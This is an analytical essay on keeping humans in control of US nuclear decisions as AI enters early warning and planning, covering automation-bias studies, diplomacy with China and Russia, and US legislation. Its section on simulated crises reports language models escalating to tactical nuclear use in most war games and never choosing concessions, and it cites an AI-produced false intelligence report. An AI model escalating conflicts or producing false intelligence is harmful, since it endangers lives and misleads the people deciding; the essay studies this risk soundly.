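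Filtering is the hardest of these cases. An officer who reviews every warning on the screen is in the loop in an ordinary sense, but cannot review a reading that the software has thrown away. If that reading came from a real missile, the software made a critical decision without anyone knowing. Plans are easier, because military staffs can spend months checking a draft that a machine wrote. A ranking of options during an attack falls between the two, since the President can see it but has little time to question it.

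The Commission's formula also seems to allow weapons to find their own targets after the first launch. Pranay Vaddi, who handled arms control on Biden's National Security Council, described to ChinaTalk a future President who approves a broad option to destroy an enemy's nuclear forces, leaving autonomous weapons already in the region to find and hit the individual targets. Vaddi said no US nuclear delivery system can do this now.

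McGuire would rule out fully autonomous nuclear weapons for now, but thought that once nuclear weapons were flying "all bets are off", and that AI might by then be making decisions about their use. This is hard to reconcile with the Commission's recommendation, which applies to any nuclear use, or with the department's promise of a human "in all cases". If a former official who pushed for the pledge expects it to hold only for the first decision, other governments may well expect the same.

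### Eight minutes to decide

Imagine that an AI system combines satellite and radar readings, reports with 98% confidence that missiles are heading for the United States, and recommends a strike on the attacker's remaining missile silos. The President has eight minutes to respond.

If the President agrees, the decision satisfies the Commission's formula because a human authorized it. It probably also satisfies the Posture Review's, provided an officer confirmed the warning and crews carry out the launch. The United States would have kept its promise even if everyone in the chain only repeated what the system reported.

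Some useful checks fit into eight minutes. Officers can call the radar sites and ask whether operators there see the missiles on their own screens. Advisers can ask whether an attack makes sense given the other government's recent behavior. In *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis*, a November article for the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, Agahi (2026) points out that software may detect a launch well but lack the political and military context needed to tell whether it is a threat. The President can also ask for options the system did not list.

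But nobody has time to find out how the software weighed its inputs or what it discarded. The 98% is especially hard to judge because a confidence figure is only as reliable as the cases engineers used to test it. Chatham House's *What happens if AI goes nuclear?* (2025) identifies the difference between peacetime and crisis data as one of the main obstacles to showing that AI is safe for nuclear decisions. AI Frontiers adds that no training data exists for fighting a nuclear war, and that an opponent might manipulate the system's input data.

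Even an accurate warning system can be wrong most of the times it sounds an alarm, because real attacks are so rare. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the chance of a real attack on a given day of a crisis is 1 in 10,000. The system detects 99% of real attacks and raises a false alarm on 1 peaceful day in 1,000. By Bayes' rule, the chance that an alarm is genuine is

(0.0001 × 0.99) ÷ (0.0001 × 0.99 + 0.9999 × 0.001) ≈ 0.09,

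or about 9%.

If a second instrument with the same error rates also reports an attack, the chance that the attack is real rises to about 99%, provided the two have no faults in common. If they share software and the second repeats the first one's false alarms half the time, the chance rises only to about 16%.

This is why the military wants both infrared and radar evidence before it trusts a warning. A system that merges the two could make warnings more accurate but still leave the President worse informed, if its single confidence score hides that the radar detected nothing. In the example, an officer could help the President most by saying whether anyone confirmed the attack without using the AI system.

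The President can also wait to see whether any warheads land, and rely on submarines to retaliate if they do. The President doesn't need to understand the software to do this, and will know the alarm was false if nothing explodes. But if the software's recommendation comes with a countdown, waiting could feel like a failure to act.

### Do people catch the machine's mistakes?

Human approval is a safeguard only if people reject bad advice reasonably often. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested this with about 9,000 adults in nine countries. The samples were national in the United States, Britain, France, Sweden, Australia, Japan and South Korea, but covered only urban adults in China and Russia. Participants tried to identify a target in an imaginary military task, received advice from either an algorithm or a human analyst, and could then change their answers.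 This let the researchers measure automation bias and its opposite, algorithm aversion.

Horowitz and Kahn found that people with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to reject the algorithm, while those who knew a little tended to trust it too much. This bias leveled off among those who knew the most. The results also depended on how difficult the task was, how much people trusted AI in general, and how competent the adviser was said to be. Most Presidents will probably know a little about AI, which would put them in the group that tended to trust it too much.

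But the participants were ordinary adults answering a survey, whereas officers who watch for missiles train for the job. In May 2025, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin gave the same task to 236 US Army cadets at West Point for *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026). The cadets showed less automation bias and less algorithm aversion than 702 people of similar age and education from the original sample.

That is encouraging, but the comparison can't show that military training was the reason. Cadets differ from other young adults in many ways, and the ones surveyed were the 45% of invited students who chose to take part. A survey that took a median of 12 minutes also can't reproduce the fear of an incoming attack. The final decision belongs to a President, who may have had no military training.

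Kahn and colleagues also cite earlier research which found that people make more automation-bias errors when a machine is consistently very accurate than when its accuracy varies. An excellent warning system might be right for years, giving the officers watching it less and less reason to doubt it.

An officer in the example might do the most good by saying "I don't know". Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, studied that answer in five experiments with 3,132 people. Participants could decline to answer difficult questions, which the researchers had chosen because the AI's advice on them was wrong. With AI available, people almost stopped declining. They were right about a third as often as people without it, yet their confidence nearly doubled. The results were similar whether participants asked for the advice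 or it appeared without their asking.

Rewarding accuracy and penalizing errors helped, but people with AI advice still suspended judgment far less often than people without it. Because the advice was wrong by design, the experiments measure how people handle bad advice, which is the relevant question for a false missile warning. They don't measure whether AI makes people perform worse overall.

There is also some evidence from real operations. In spring 2026, during the war with Iran, US forces prepared to board a Chinese ship because of an intelligence report that it was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons program. The report was false, and an analyst had used AI to produce it, according to Lillis and Cohen (2026) in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*. Keating (2026) notes in *Human oversight won’t solve AI warfare’s risks* that aircraft were already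 in the air when somebody found the mistake, and that one source thought the incident "almost started a war".

Keating calls this an apparent textbook case of automation bias. That may be right, but the public account does not explain how the analyst used the software, and there were bad intelligence reports long before AI. People did eventually catch the error, but they had more than eight minutes to do so.

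### Language models in simulated crises

Other experiments put language models in the role of a leader. Rivera and colleagues (2024) found that several models tended to escalate simplified conflicts. Lamparth and colleagues (2024) compared models with national security experts in a US-China crisis scenario. According to Kenneth Payne's *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), the models were significantly more aggressive than the experts, and the framing of the scenario strongly affected them.

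Payne, who works at King's College London, then ran a larger test with newer models: OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. They played 21 games, 329 turns in all, as leaders of rival nuclear powers. On each turn, a model assessed the situation and predicted its opponent's move. It then announced an intention and chose an action, which could differ from the announced intention. Both sides moved at the same time, and their options ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

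Claude used tactical nuclear weapons in 86% of its games, Gemini in 79% and GPT-5.2 in 64%. Both sides engaged in nuclear signaling, such as alerts and threats, in 95% of games. That figure is easy to mistake for the rate of nuclear use. All-out nuclear war was rare. Gemini chose it once, and GPT-5.2 reached it twice, but only because random accidents in the simulation replaced its chosen actions with more violent ones.

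One model, GPT-5.2, used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its games without a deadline and in every game with one. The deadlines came with particular scenarios, so Payne could not fully separate their effect from that of the scenarios.

These numbers are weak evidence of how likely a real nuclear war is. Each model played only 14 sides, counting both sides of its game against itself, and no humans played for comparison. *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, a critique posted on the forum LessWrong, objects that the accidents could only escalate a game and began only after it had reached the nuclear level. The three models are no longer current, and two were fairly cheap even at the time. Vaddi also told ChinaTalk that "some people just like to pretend to use nukes", and that some war games need a player to use nuclear weapons so that researchers can study what follows.

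The game also had no radar operators, launch crews or President who could say no. It tested models as leaders, but the dispute over the Posture Review's wording is mostly about models as advisers.

The models could choose from eight kinds of concession, from a minimal one to complete surrender, but none ever chose one, even when losing. If a model that behaved this way drew up a President's options, the list might contain several ways to strike and no way to back down. The President would still choose freely, but from a list that a machine had already narrowed. Kimball raises this danger in the Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026), warning of computer-generated menus that leave out more creative solutions.

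The order and framing of such a list might matter too. *When Our Minds Go Nuclear* (2026) cites decades of psychological research in which subtle cues in the context of a choice led people away from purely rational decisions. It argues that this casts doubt on the assumption that leaders will hold back from a nuclear attack if they understand that the harms outweigh the benefits. In *What Happens When AI Is the President's Advisor?*, Yarhi-Milo (2026) worries about a less visible influence, that AI will return a leader's own assumptions "with the authority of objective analysis".

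In *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war*, an October 2026 analysis for the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, the psychologist Paul Slovic and Lin argue that current AI could trigger a nuclear war by amplifying blind spots in human thinking, speeding up escalation and flooding leaders with information. In a 2020 book chapter, written before AI advisers were a practical possibility, they argued that people rely mostly on fast, intuitive reactions, which may be the worst way to decide about nuclear weapons.

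This argument makes it harder to treat the human as the safe part of the system. But it only describes ways a crisis could go wrong and does not show how likely any of them is. A leader without AI has the same blind spots and may have worse information.

### The case for AI in warning

The Commission expected AI to make false alarms rarer, and the technical case for this is good. Agahi describes software that Northrop Grumman was developing for the US Space Force in 2024 to reduce false missile tracks. The software uses an object's speed, shape and altitude to assess whether it is likely to be a missile. Other software could compare the heat of a suspected launch with records of known missiles, or detect unusual readings that suggest a broken sensor. Detecting technical faults early would be valuable because they have caused several nuclear false alarms.

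If better software cut false alarms in the earlier example from 1 peaceful day in 1,000 to 1 in 100,000, the chance that any given alarm was genuine would rise from about 9% to about 91%. The President would have much better reason to believe a warning, and officers would face far fewer alarms that might frighten someone into a mistake.

It would be hard to prove that the software is that good. One false alarm in 100,000 days is one in about 274 years, so no realistic period of peacetime operation could confirm that rate. Engineers would have to rely on simulated attacks and guess what a real one would look like. A filter that removes more false tracks may also remove more real ones. For early warning, missing real tracks may be better than reporting false ones, as long as enough US forces would survive a surprise attack to retaliate.

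AI might also save time. Vaddi suggested that a model could combine intelligence a few minutes faster than people can, and perhaps more accurately, which would give the President longer to think. That would be a large share of the ten minutes or less that a President might have. But the President might not get that extra time. Isabelle Williams warns in the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* (September 2026) that AI could instead shorten the time for decisions until people have to depend on it to keep up. If both sides in a crisis gain the same few minutes, each may use them to act sooner.

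People can also do harm by ignoring a machine. In 1988 the US warship Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the plane as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification and relied on their own mistaken judgment. A rule that always favored human instinct over the instruments would not have saved the passengers.

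So the argument for allowing AI in early warning is reasonable, and both formulas permit it. The argument for letting software recommend a nuclear response is weaker. Whether a missile track is false has a right answer, which engineers can test for at least in simulation, but whether to retaliate, and against what, is a political judgment. Vaddi said that if cold analysis were enough, the government could have fed its war plans to a computer long ago.

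### Turning the principle into procedure

Kimball considers the human-in-the-loop principle necessary but insufficient, because governments have not agreed on definitions or means of accountability. The Arms Control Association's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) likewise argues that security agreements must turn the principle into operational safeguards. Several proposals would do this, with very different drawbacks.

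Independent confirmation would probably help the President in the example most. The military could keep at least one route from sensor to officer that does not pass through the AI system, and require that officer to report separately. This would extend a practice the military already trusts. It would slow the process somewhat, and planners would need to resist merging every feed into one display.

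A second person could also help. In a declaration quoted by Angry Planet's *Which Way to Armageddon?*, Nobel laureates asked nuclear-armed states to allow more time for judging whether information is reliable and to involve at least two people in any decision to use nuclear force. In the United States, the second requirement would end the President's sole authority, a much bigger change than anything the Commission proposed. It would add less protection if both people relied on the same information.

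Testing standards could measure the human and the machine together. They might require exercises in which the AI system sometimes reports a convincing false attack and evaluators count how often officers notice. If officers approved nine false warnings out of ten, their approval would not be much of a safeguard, however accurate the software was. The experiments also suggest a simple procedure. Horowitz and Kahn had people commit to a judgment before seeing any advice, and warning officers could do the same, so that any disagreement with the machine would at least be visible.

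By October 2024, nearly 60 countries had endorsed a political declaration on military AI in general. It urges states to train personnel in the limits of their systems and to reduce the risk of automation bias, but sets no minimum standard for either.

Software can do some of the checking. In February 2026, a US strike on a school in Minab, Iran, killed more than 150 people, most of them children. Keating reports that outdated data was the likely cause. After the strike, Palantir changed its Maven targeting system to review the underlying intelligence again before making recommendations. Such a review might catch an old record, but it does not independently confirm the intelligence if the system uses the same sources twice.

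Kimball also wants technical talks on automated "firebreaks", which would block AI-enabled actions that lead toward nuclear escalation. Like the tripwires the Commission suggested, firebreaks have a gap, since someone has to define in advance which actions lead toward escalation. Kimball's proposal to move away from plans for prompt retaliation is simpler and would give people more time to check a warning, whatever software produced it.

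The broadest proposal is the fail-safe review, an independent check for anything that could lead to a mistaken launch. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Failsafe Review* describes the American precedent. In the early 1990s, Defense Secretary Dick Cheney asked Jeane Kirkpatrick, a former ambassador to the United Nations, to lead a review of nuclear command and control, and the government later adopted some of the improvements it identified. Congress ordered the next one three decades later.

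Williams argues that such reviews now have to cover AI, and that this changes how they work. Earlier reviewers could assume that systems behaved largely as their designers intended and that engineers could test them adequately, but neither assumption is safe for advanced AI. Williams also notes that the people who build frontier models generally don't understand nuclear operations, and many nuclear operators don't understand the models, so a useful review would need both groups.

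A review of this kind could settle what the Posture Review left open by going through the launch chain and recording which actions are critical and what the person responsible for each one must be able to check. Most of the findings would have to be secret, which would limit how much they could reassure Russia or China. Each government could still run its own review without waiting for the others.

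## Did China and Russia make matching commitments?

In November 2024, President Xi Jinping agreed with President Biden that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Russia appears to have made no such commitment. The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence had wanted the United States to state the principle first, press both countries to follow, and condemn them internationally if they refused.

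### Two years of asking China

The United States published a commitment in October 2022, after Britain and France had made similar ones. In June 2023 Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, told the Arms Control Association that the five permanent members of the UN Security Council, which include China and Russia, could agree to keep a human in the loop for nuclear command and use. The five did not follow with a joint statement on the subject.

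Biden and Xi met at Woodside, California, that November and agreed to begin government talks on AI, but did not agree on nuclear weapons. CNAS (2026) wrote that reaching agreement took "a year of grinding diplomacy". Beijing often suspects that American proposals to reduce risk are meant to hold China back, so it had reason to hesitate even over a promise that required little of it.

The most public request came on May 2, 2024. According to GZERO Media's *Keep the nuclear codes away from that robot*, Paul Dean of the State Department said that the United States would welcome a statement from China and Russia that humans would keep control of nuclear weapons. This was closer to an invitation, though GZERO Media called it a warning.

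American and Chinese officials held their first formal talks on AI in Geneva later that month. In *How China and the U.S. Can Expand Artificial Intelligence Cooperation*, Sun Chenghao, a researcher at Tsinghua University in Beijing, calls the meeting "a cautious but meaningful step" that made AI a regular subject of talks between the governments. In *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) say the meeting stalled, and want future delegations to pair senior officials with technical experts. In July, China suspended separate talks on arms control to protest US arms sales to Taiwan.

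In September 2024, China declined to sign a nonbinding "blueprint for action" at a meeting of governments in Seoul on the responsible military use of AI. The blueprint called for human control and involvement in all actions concerning nuclear use. GZERO Media's *China's nuclear noncommitment* reports that about 60 of the 100 countries present adopted it. The White House had already disclosed that China refused to limit nuclear decisions to humans.

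### The sentence from Lima

Biden and Xi met again on November 16, 2024, during a summit of Pacific countries in Lima, Peru. The White House announced that they had affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons".

Sullivan told reporters that the two countries had never said this together. When a reporter asked whether and how Beijing had changed its position since Seoul, Sullivan would not speak for China and said only that the two sides "did not have this agreement at Woodside" and now did, according to the White House transcript.

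China may have accepted the Lima statement without changing its position, because the statement was a smaller commitment than the Seoul blueprint it had refused two months earlier. The blueprint used much the same language as the 2022 working paper by the United States, Britain and France, which covered the actions that inform and carry out a nuclear decision. At Lima, the two leaders mentioned only the decision itself. China may also have preferred a statement between two great powers to a document that other governments had drafted. Neither China nor the United States has said which reason mattered.

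If the first explanation is right, the Commission chose its terms well. Its proposed commitment covered only who authorizes nuclear use, and China accepted something close to that.

Chinese accounts of the Lima meeting have a different emphasis. The Chinese state media reports quoted in DW's *Biden, Xi Jinping meet for the last time at Peru summit* (2024) covered Xi's readiness to work with President-elect Donald Trump and four "red lines" for Washington, including Taiwan. But Sun treats the nuclear statement as a real agreement, describing an "important consensus" that nuclear weapons should always be under human control.

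Taken literally, Sun's version is broader than the American text, because human control of the *weapons*, rather than only of the *decision* to use them, could require people to take part in a launch after a leader has ordered it. Shanahan, the retired general who once ran the Pentagon's AI center, also cites Lima as evidence of a consensus covering both the authorization and the execution of a launch. The White House sentence supports a consensus only on authorization. Sun is an academic summarizing the agreement in an article, so the difference doesn't show that Beijing accepted a wider duty.

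### What the two leaders left open

The sentence is vague even on the point it covers. The leaders "affirmed the need" for human control, which is a shared opinion about what should happen. The Defense Department's Nuclear Posture Review had made the firmer statement that the United States "will maintain" a human in the loop. The leaders also didn't define human control. A leader who gives software a standing order to retaliate could claim to have controlled the decision in advance, though most people would probably think that broke the agreement.

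The White House put the sentence in a paragraph about AI that also urged caution with military AI. The paragraph included nothing specific about AI in early warning or war planning, so a leader in either country could approve a machine's recommendation within minutes and still keep to the agreement.

There was no way to check compliance, and the leaders announced no further meeting on the subject. Sullivan hoped the agreement would be "the start of something" but said he was not predicting further steps. Biden had two months left in office, and Sullivan answered "No, obviously not" when a reporter asked whether there was any assurance that Trump would carry out the agreement.

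Sullivan's defense of the agreement is more modest than the Commission's case for seeking one. He did not think either country was about to give AI control of its nuclear weapons. He worried about the longer-term danger of two nuclear powers with advanced AI being unable to agree on "basically anything" in either field, and he wanted to start with a simple principle. On this view, the agreement was mainly useful as practice for harder ones, so its value depends largely on whether harder ones followed.

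In June, *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* (Scharre and Depp, 2026) gave a similar assessment. It called Lima a "valuable first step", described overall progress as modest, and said much work was still needed. Paul Scharre, who had been a consultant to the Commission, and Michael Depp had argued for a Chinese commitment in 2024.

### What Trump and Xi agreed

Little happened in the first year after Lima. According to CNAS, China raised AI as a possible area of cooperation when Trump and Xi met in South Korea in October 2025, but they did not discuss it in depth. No further talks had taken place by early May 2026.

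Contacts then became more frequent. Trump and Xi met in Beijing later that month and agreed to start a dialogue on AI between their governments, according to *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (2026), from Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS). Before Xi's state visit to Washington in September, U.S. and Chinese economic officials met in New York and discussed sharing information on AI risks and warning each other of threats, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *US, China agree to open AI incident reporting channel*.

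At the White House on September 24, Xi said the two countries should keep the development of AI "always under human control". The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026) contrasted this with Trump's recent argument for unfettered development. During the three-day visit, the governments agreed to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents and to establish the dialogue, with an exchange due in November. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official texts. They differ mainly in that the White House calls the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for it. Neither quoted passage mentions nuclear weapons.

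The summit also produced a promise to speed up work on military crisis communications. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reported no major breakthroughs but cited analysts who thought the new working groups could help keep disputes from escalating. Of these measures, crisis communications could do the most to prevent a nuclear war by mistake, because an officer who doubts a warning could learn more from a working hotline to the other capital than from a promise made years earlier.

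Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. The next day, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed "humans should always be involved" in military decisions that AI makes, and that AI should not be autonomous in major military actions. Bessent did not mention nuclear weapons in these remarks, which AsiaOne reported in *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

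Bessent's version covers more kinds of weapon than the Lima statement did, since a large conventional attack is also a major military action. But it requires only that a human be "involved", whereas Biden and Xi had spoken of human *control* over a decision. A person who switches on a system and leaves it to choose its targets is involved, so this wording would do little to restrain autonomous weapons, which the Commission had refused to support banning.

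The Chinese government's account is much less specific. In Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi says the two countries should work together on AI safety and ensure that AI "always remains under human control". The article attributes this to Xi alone and mentions no agreement on military decisions. Nine days after the meeting, Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) noted that neither side had explained how the understanding would work.

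| Statement | What humans should control or take part in | Names nuclear weapons? | China's position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul blueprint, September 2024 | Actions concerning nuclear use | Yes | Did not join |
| Biden and Xi in Lima, November 2024 | The decision to use nuclear weapons | Yes | Agreed |
| Trump and Xi in Shenzhen, November 2026, according to Bessent | Military decisions involving AI, especially major actions | No | Agreed, by the American account |
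| The same meeting, according to Xinhua | AI in general | No | Xi called for it |

Trump doesn't seem to have withdrawn from the Lima statement, and the Shenzhen understanding would cover nuclear use if Bessent described it accurately. But a Treasury Secretary's summary on television is a poor substitute for an explicit statement about nuclear weapons. The two leaders could remove the doubt by repeating the Lima wording, which would require no greater concession than Biden and Xi made.

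### Proposals for a fuller agreement

Experts who take part in unofficial talks between the Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University have suggested ways to build on Lima. In *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain*, Sisson starts with how to choose which dangers to tackle first. The usual method multiplies how likely an event is by how much harm it would do, but nobody has a good way to estimate how likely an AI-related military crisis is. Sisson suggests instead counting the ways a kind of system could cause a crisis, or starting with the systems closest to being ready for use.

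Colin Kahl, the Pentagon's top policy official when it wrote the 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, responded to Sisson with a list of practical steps. In one, the United States and China would supplement the Lima agreement with a promise not to use AI to interfere with each other's nuclear command, control and communications.

This would address a danger that the Commission's pledge does not cover. Perimeter, the Soviet "dead hand" system, treated lost contact with the leadership as one sign that an enemy had struck. If an AI-assisted cyberattack cut a government off from its nuclear forces during a crisis, its officers might also conclude that an enemy had struck.

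But the promise would be harder to keep than the one on launch decisions. Military planners may want to be able to disable an enemy's launch system, so a government that made the promise would lose a useful capability, and it would be worse off if the other cheated. An intruder who is only spying on a command network can also look like one preparing to sabotage it. And since Kahl's wording covers only interference that uses AI, a government could argue that its hackers hadn't used any.

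Kahl recognizes that an outsider can't easily tell whether a drone or satellite uses AI, and that letting foreigners look closely enough to check could expose military secrets. Most of the other items on the list are meant to avoid this problem. The two countries could tell each other about exercises involving AI, or exchange documents on how they test it without sharing the code. They could also agree on ways to confirm that a message on an official crisis line is genuine and not an AI fake, which both would want even if they didn't trust each other on anything else.

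Sun, responding to Sisson in the same publication, argues that human control must be demonstrable, not just asserted, because the person's role is often reduced to "formal approval or symbolic oversight". The main weakness of the Lima sentence is that it only asserts control. It matters that a Chinese participant raised this problem, even though Sun offers no way to demonstrate control over a secret launch system.

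Sun would nevertheless allow nuclear command to have a human either "in the loop" or "on the loop". With a human "on the loop", the machine acts by itself while a person supervises and can stop it, which is a looser standard than the American one. Applied to a launch, it could mean that missiles would be fired unless a person stopped them in time. Sun was discussing nuclear command and the choice of targets together, and may not have meant this for the launch decision. The two governments would still have to settle this before they could say that they meant the same thing by "human control".

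Sun also thinks it may be impractical to separate the missiles, bombers and satellite links that serve both nuclear and conventional forces. A promise about nuclear weapons doesn't settle what software is allowed to do in a missile unit that could be carrying either kind of warhead.

Experts also disagree about what sort of talks would help. CNAS proposed working-level talks on AI in nuclear operations and urged Trump to begin with nuclear weapons. MacCarthy and Schonander want the new government dialogue to remain a modest exchange of technical practices, without arms-control-style bargaining. Their approach is more likely to keep the talks going, and the subjects they recommend include reliability failures, a serious concern in missile warning. But engineers who compare testing methods can't decide what a President or a general secretary may delegate to a machine, so the countries probably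 need both kinds of talks.

### Russia and the closed channel

In 2021 the subject looked easier to raise with Russia than with China. Biden and President Vladimir Putin started a Strategic Stability Dialogue that June, three months after the Commission published its report. The Commission had wanted the United States to discuss AI with Russia in this kind of forum. Washington suspended the dialogue after Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022.

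By then the United States had not made the commitment itself. Its regular talks with Moscow stopped before it had a declaration to ask Russia to match. The Biden administration could have tested Russia's response by issuing a one-sentence statement in the spring of 2021, as the Commission's advice allowed.

In February 2023 Putin suspended Russia's participation in New START, the last treaty limiting the two countries' long-range nuclear weapons. Sullivan offered that June to discuss nuclear arms control without first settling other disputes. In January 2024 Foreign Minister Sergei Lavrov rejected holding such talks while the United States was supporting Ukraine. Russia had therefore already refused to discuss nuclear limits separately from the war when Dean appealed to Moscow that May.

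Russia has made statements that come close to the pledge. In January 2022 it joined the United States, China, Britain and France in saying that each would strengthen its measures against unauthorized or unintended nuclear use. The five states did not mention AI. In UN talks on autonomous weapons, Russian diplomats have accepted the need for human control but insisted that each state should decide what form that control takes. Russia has also resisted, in multilateral forums, language on human control of nuclear weapons.

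The nearest equivalent is in Russia's nuclear doctrine. The new version, which Putin approved on November 19, 2024, three days after the Lima meeting, leaves the decision to use nuclear weapons with the Russian president. Like the sentence the Commission cited from the American handbook, this implies that a human decides but does not rule out authorizing a machine in advance.

Russia may have a reason to leave this unclear. In July 2025, during an argument with Trump on social media, Dmitry Medvedev, a former president who is now deputy chairman of Russia's Security Council, reminded Trump of the "Dead Hand". Trump responded by announcing he had ordered two nuclear submarines to move. Even if duty officers make the final decision in Perimeter, the system is more frightening when foreigners don't know how much of it is automatic, and a pledge would reduce that advantage.

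So Russia's silence is weak evidence that it has automated its launches, because a government that keeps officers in charge might also stay silent to keep its opponents uncertain.

### How much credit for the Commission's strategy?

With China, events followed the order the Commission had recommended. The United States stated the principle, asked China to match it, and eventually got an agreement. Stating it first probably helped, since American diplomats would have found it awkward to ask Xi for a promise that their own President had not made.

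Others can also claim credit for the result. Brookings' *How unchecked AI could trigger a nuclear war* credits five years of talks between Brookings and Tsinghua University with laying the groundwork. Brookings has an interest in saying so, but the claim is plausible. The talks began before the Commission made its recommendation and had reached 14 rounds by mid-2026. Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026) describes them as a place to test ideas before governments have fully developed their positions. A Chinese expert who had discussed human control there could have explained it to officials in Beijing as something more than an American demand.

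The Commission doubted that China would commit because Chinese participants in unofficial talks had hesitated, but three years later Beijing accepted more than their hesitation had suggested it would.

According to the White House, China refused for a time, but there is little sign that the United States ever mounted the pressure campaign the Commission had recommended. The United States disclosed the refusal, asked China again in public, and supported a Seoul text that China declined to sign. These steps may have slightly embarrassed China. Over the same period, the two governments co-sponsored each other's UN resolutions on AI, which is hard to reconcile with a serious effort to isolate China on the subject. Private pressure may have been stronger.

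The United States condemned Russia's nuclear threats during the war in Ukraine and imposed heavy sanctions over the invasion. It does not seem to have pressed Russia separately over its lack of a pledge on AI. Russia was already willing to bear the sanctions, so one more complaint would hardly have changed its nuclear policy.

The Chinese case therefore supports the first half of the Commission's strategy better than the second. Patient requests and a narrow text got Xi to agree, and a louder campaign might have made agreeing harder for him. The result also depended on Biden and Xi both wanting something to show for their last meeting, and Biden and Putin had no such meeting after 2021.

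## Has the United States kept to the commitment since 2022?

Nothing public shows that the United States has let a machine decide whether to use nuclear weapons since October 2022, when it promised to keep a human "in the loop". But outsiders can't inspect its launch systems, so most of the evidence is what officials have said and what Congress has written. Until the end of the Biden administration, official statements were fairly consistent and the law lagged behind them. The Trump administration then voted against a UN resolution on the subject and began a review that could replace the 2022 policy.

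### The clause that disappeared

In February 2023, at a conference in The Hague, the State Department published a nonbinding Political Declaration on the military use of AI and invited other governments to endorse it. The declaration listed good practices, mostly on subjects such as testing and training. Under one clause, states should keep humans in control of every action critical to informing and carrying out decisions on nuclear use. The clause's wording came almost directly from the working paper that the United States, Britain and France had written the previous summer.

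With this clause, the United States asked other countries to match its promise. The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence had wanted such a request, but the Nuclear Posture Review had not included one. The revised declaration that the State Department released that November omitted the clause, and nearly 60 countries went on to endorse that version.

The new text doesn't explain the deletion, but the State Department was trying to attract as many endorsements as possible. Very few countries have nuclear weapons, and the clause gave the rest nothing to carry out. Governments that want to abolish nuclear weapons may also have disliked endorsing a rule about how to use them properly. Two years later, many such governments backed a UN resolution on AI and nuclear command. Three of its four numbered paragraphs included "pending the total elimination of nuclear weapons", a phrase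 missing from the American clause.

The United States probably deleted the clause to win endorsements, not because it was having second thoughts about the promise. In September 2024 it supported the Seoul blueprint, which contained much the same clause, and two months later Biden made the Lima statement with Xi. Still, the deletion left the most widely endorsed American text on military AI without the limit that the Commission had considered most urgent.

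### What the law requires

An administration can drop a policy set out in a Nuclear Posture Review at any time, so some members of Congress tried to put the commitment to human control into law. In April 2023 Senator Ed Markey and Representatives Ted Lieu and Don Beyer, all Democrats, and Representative Ken Buck, a Republican, introduced the Block Nuclear Launch by Autonomous Artificial Intelligence Act. It would have barred the government from spending money to use an autonomous system without "meaningful human control" to launch a nuclear weapon or choose targets for a launch. The sponsors said the bill would write the Pentagon's existing policy into law and follow through on the Commission's recommendation.

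The bill went further than the Commission's recommendation by covering targeting. It would not have stopped software from assessing a warning or advising the President. Congress never voted on it, and it expired when that Congress ended in January 2025.

The Biden White House went further in October 2024, issuing rules on AI for the national security agencies. Among other things, the rules barred agencies from using AI to remove the human "in the loop" from actions critical to informing and executing a President's decision to start or end nuclear use. This turned the Nuclear Posture Review's sentence into an order to agencies and applied it explicitly to AI. But a later President can withdraw such rules. Trump signed a memorandum on AI in national security in June 2026. If it replaced Biden's rules, the prohibition remains in force only if the new text repeats it.

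Congress first legislated on the subject in December 2024, in section 1638 of the defense authorization act for fiscal 2025. The section declares it US policy that the use of AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards, including the principle that people must take positive action to carry out a President's decision to use nuclear weapons.

Section 1638 is a statement of policy, so it sets out what Congress thinks should happen but doesn't cut off funding, set a penalty or require a report. It also deals with the people who carry out a decision to use nuclear weapons, while the Commission was concerned with who makes that decision.

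The National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal year 2026 became law on December 18, 2025. AI Law Wiki's *NDAA FY2026 AI Provisions* calls it the most comprehensive yet on AI. LawAI, a group that studies AI law, considers five of its AI provisions particularly important. They include a steering committee on the future of AI and a policy on waivers for autonomous weapons, but none of the five bans automated nuclear launch.

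A real ban may be closer now. On June 10, 2026, the Senate Armed Services Committee finished its draft of the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal 2027. The draft would categorically prohibit using AI or autonomous systems for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon", according to *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026). Most of the language on autonomous weapons and military AI came from two senior Democrats, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, and the committee's Republican majority accepted it.

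The word "detonation" closes a gap in the 2023 bill. A person could order the launch of an uncrewed vehicle carrying a nuclear weapon and let its software decide later whether to detonate the weapon. The Senate text would forbid that, but a rule covering only the launch might not.

The draft has other gaps. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand had introduced a separate bill on June 2 to ban AI from nuclear targeting, but the committee did not adopt that ban. Under its draft, a model could apparently still choose the targets for a strike that a President then approved. The draft also doesn't mention the decision to stop a nuclear war, which the 2022 promise covers.

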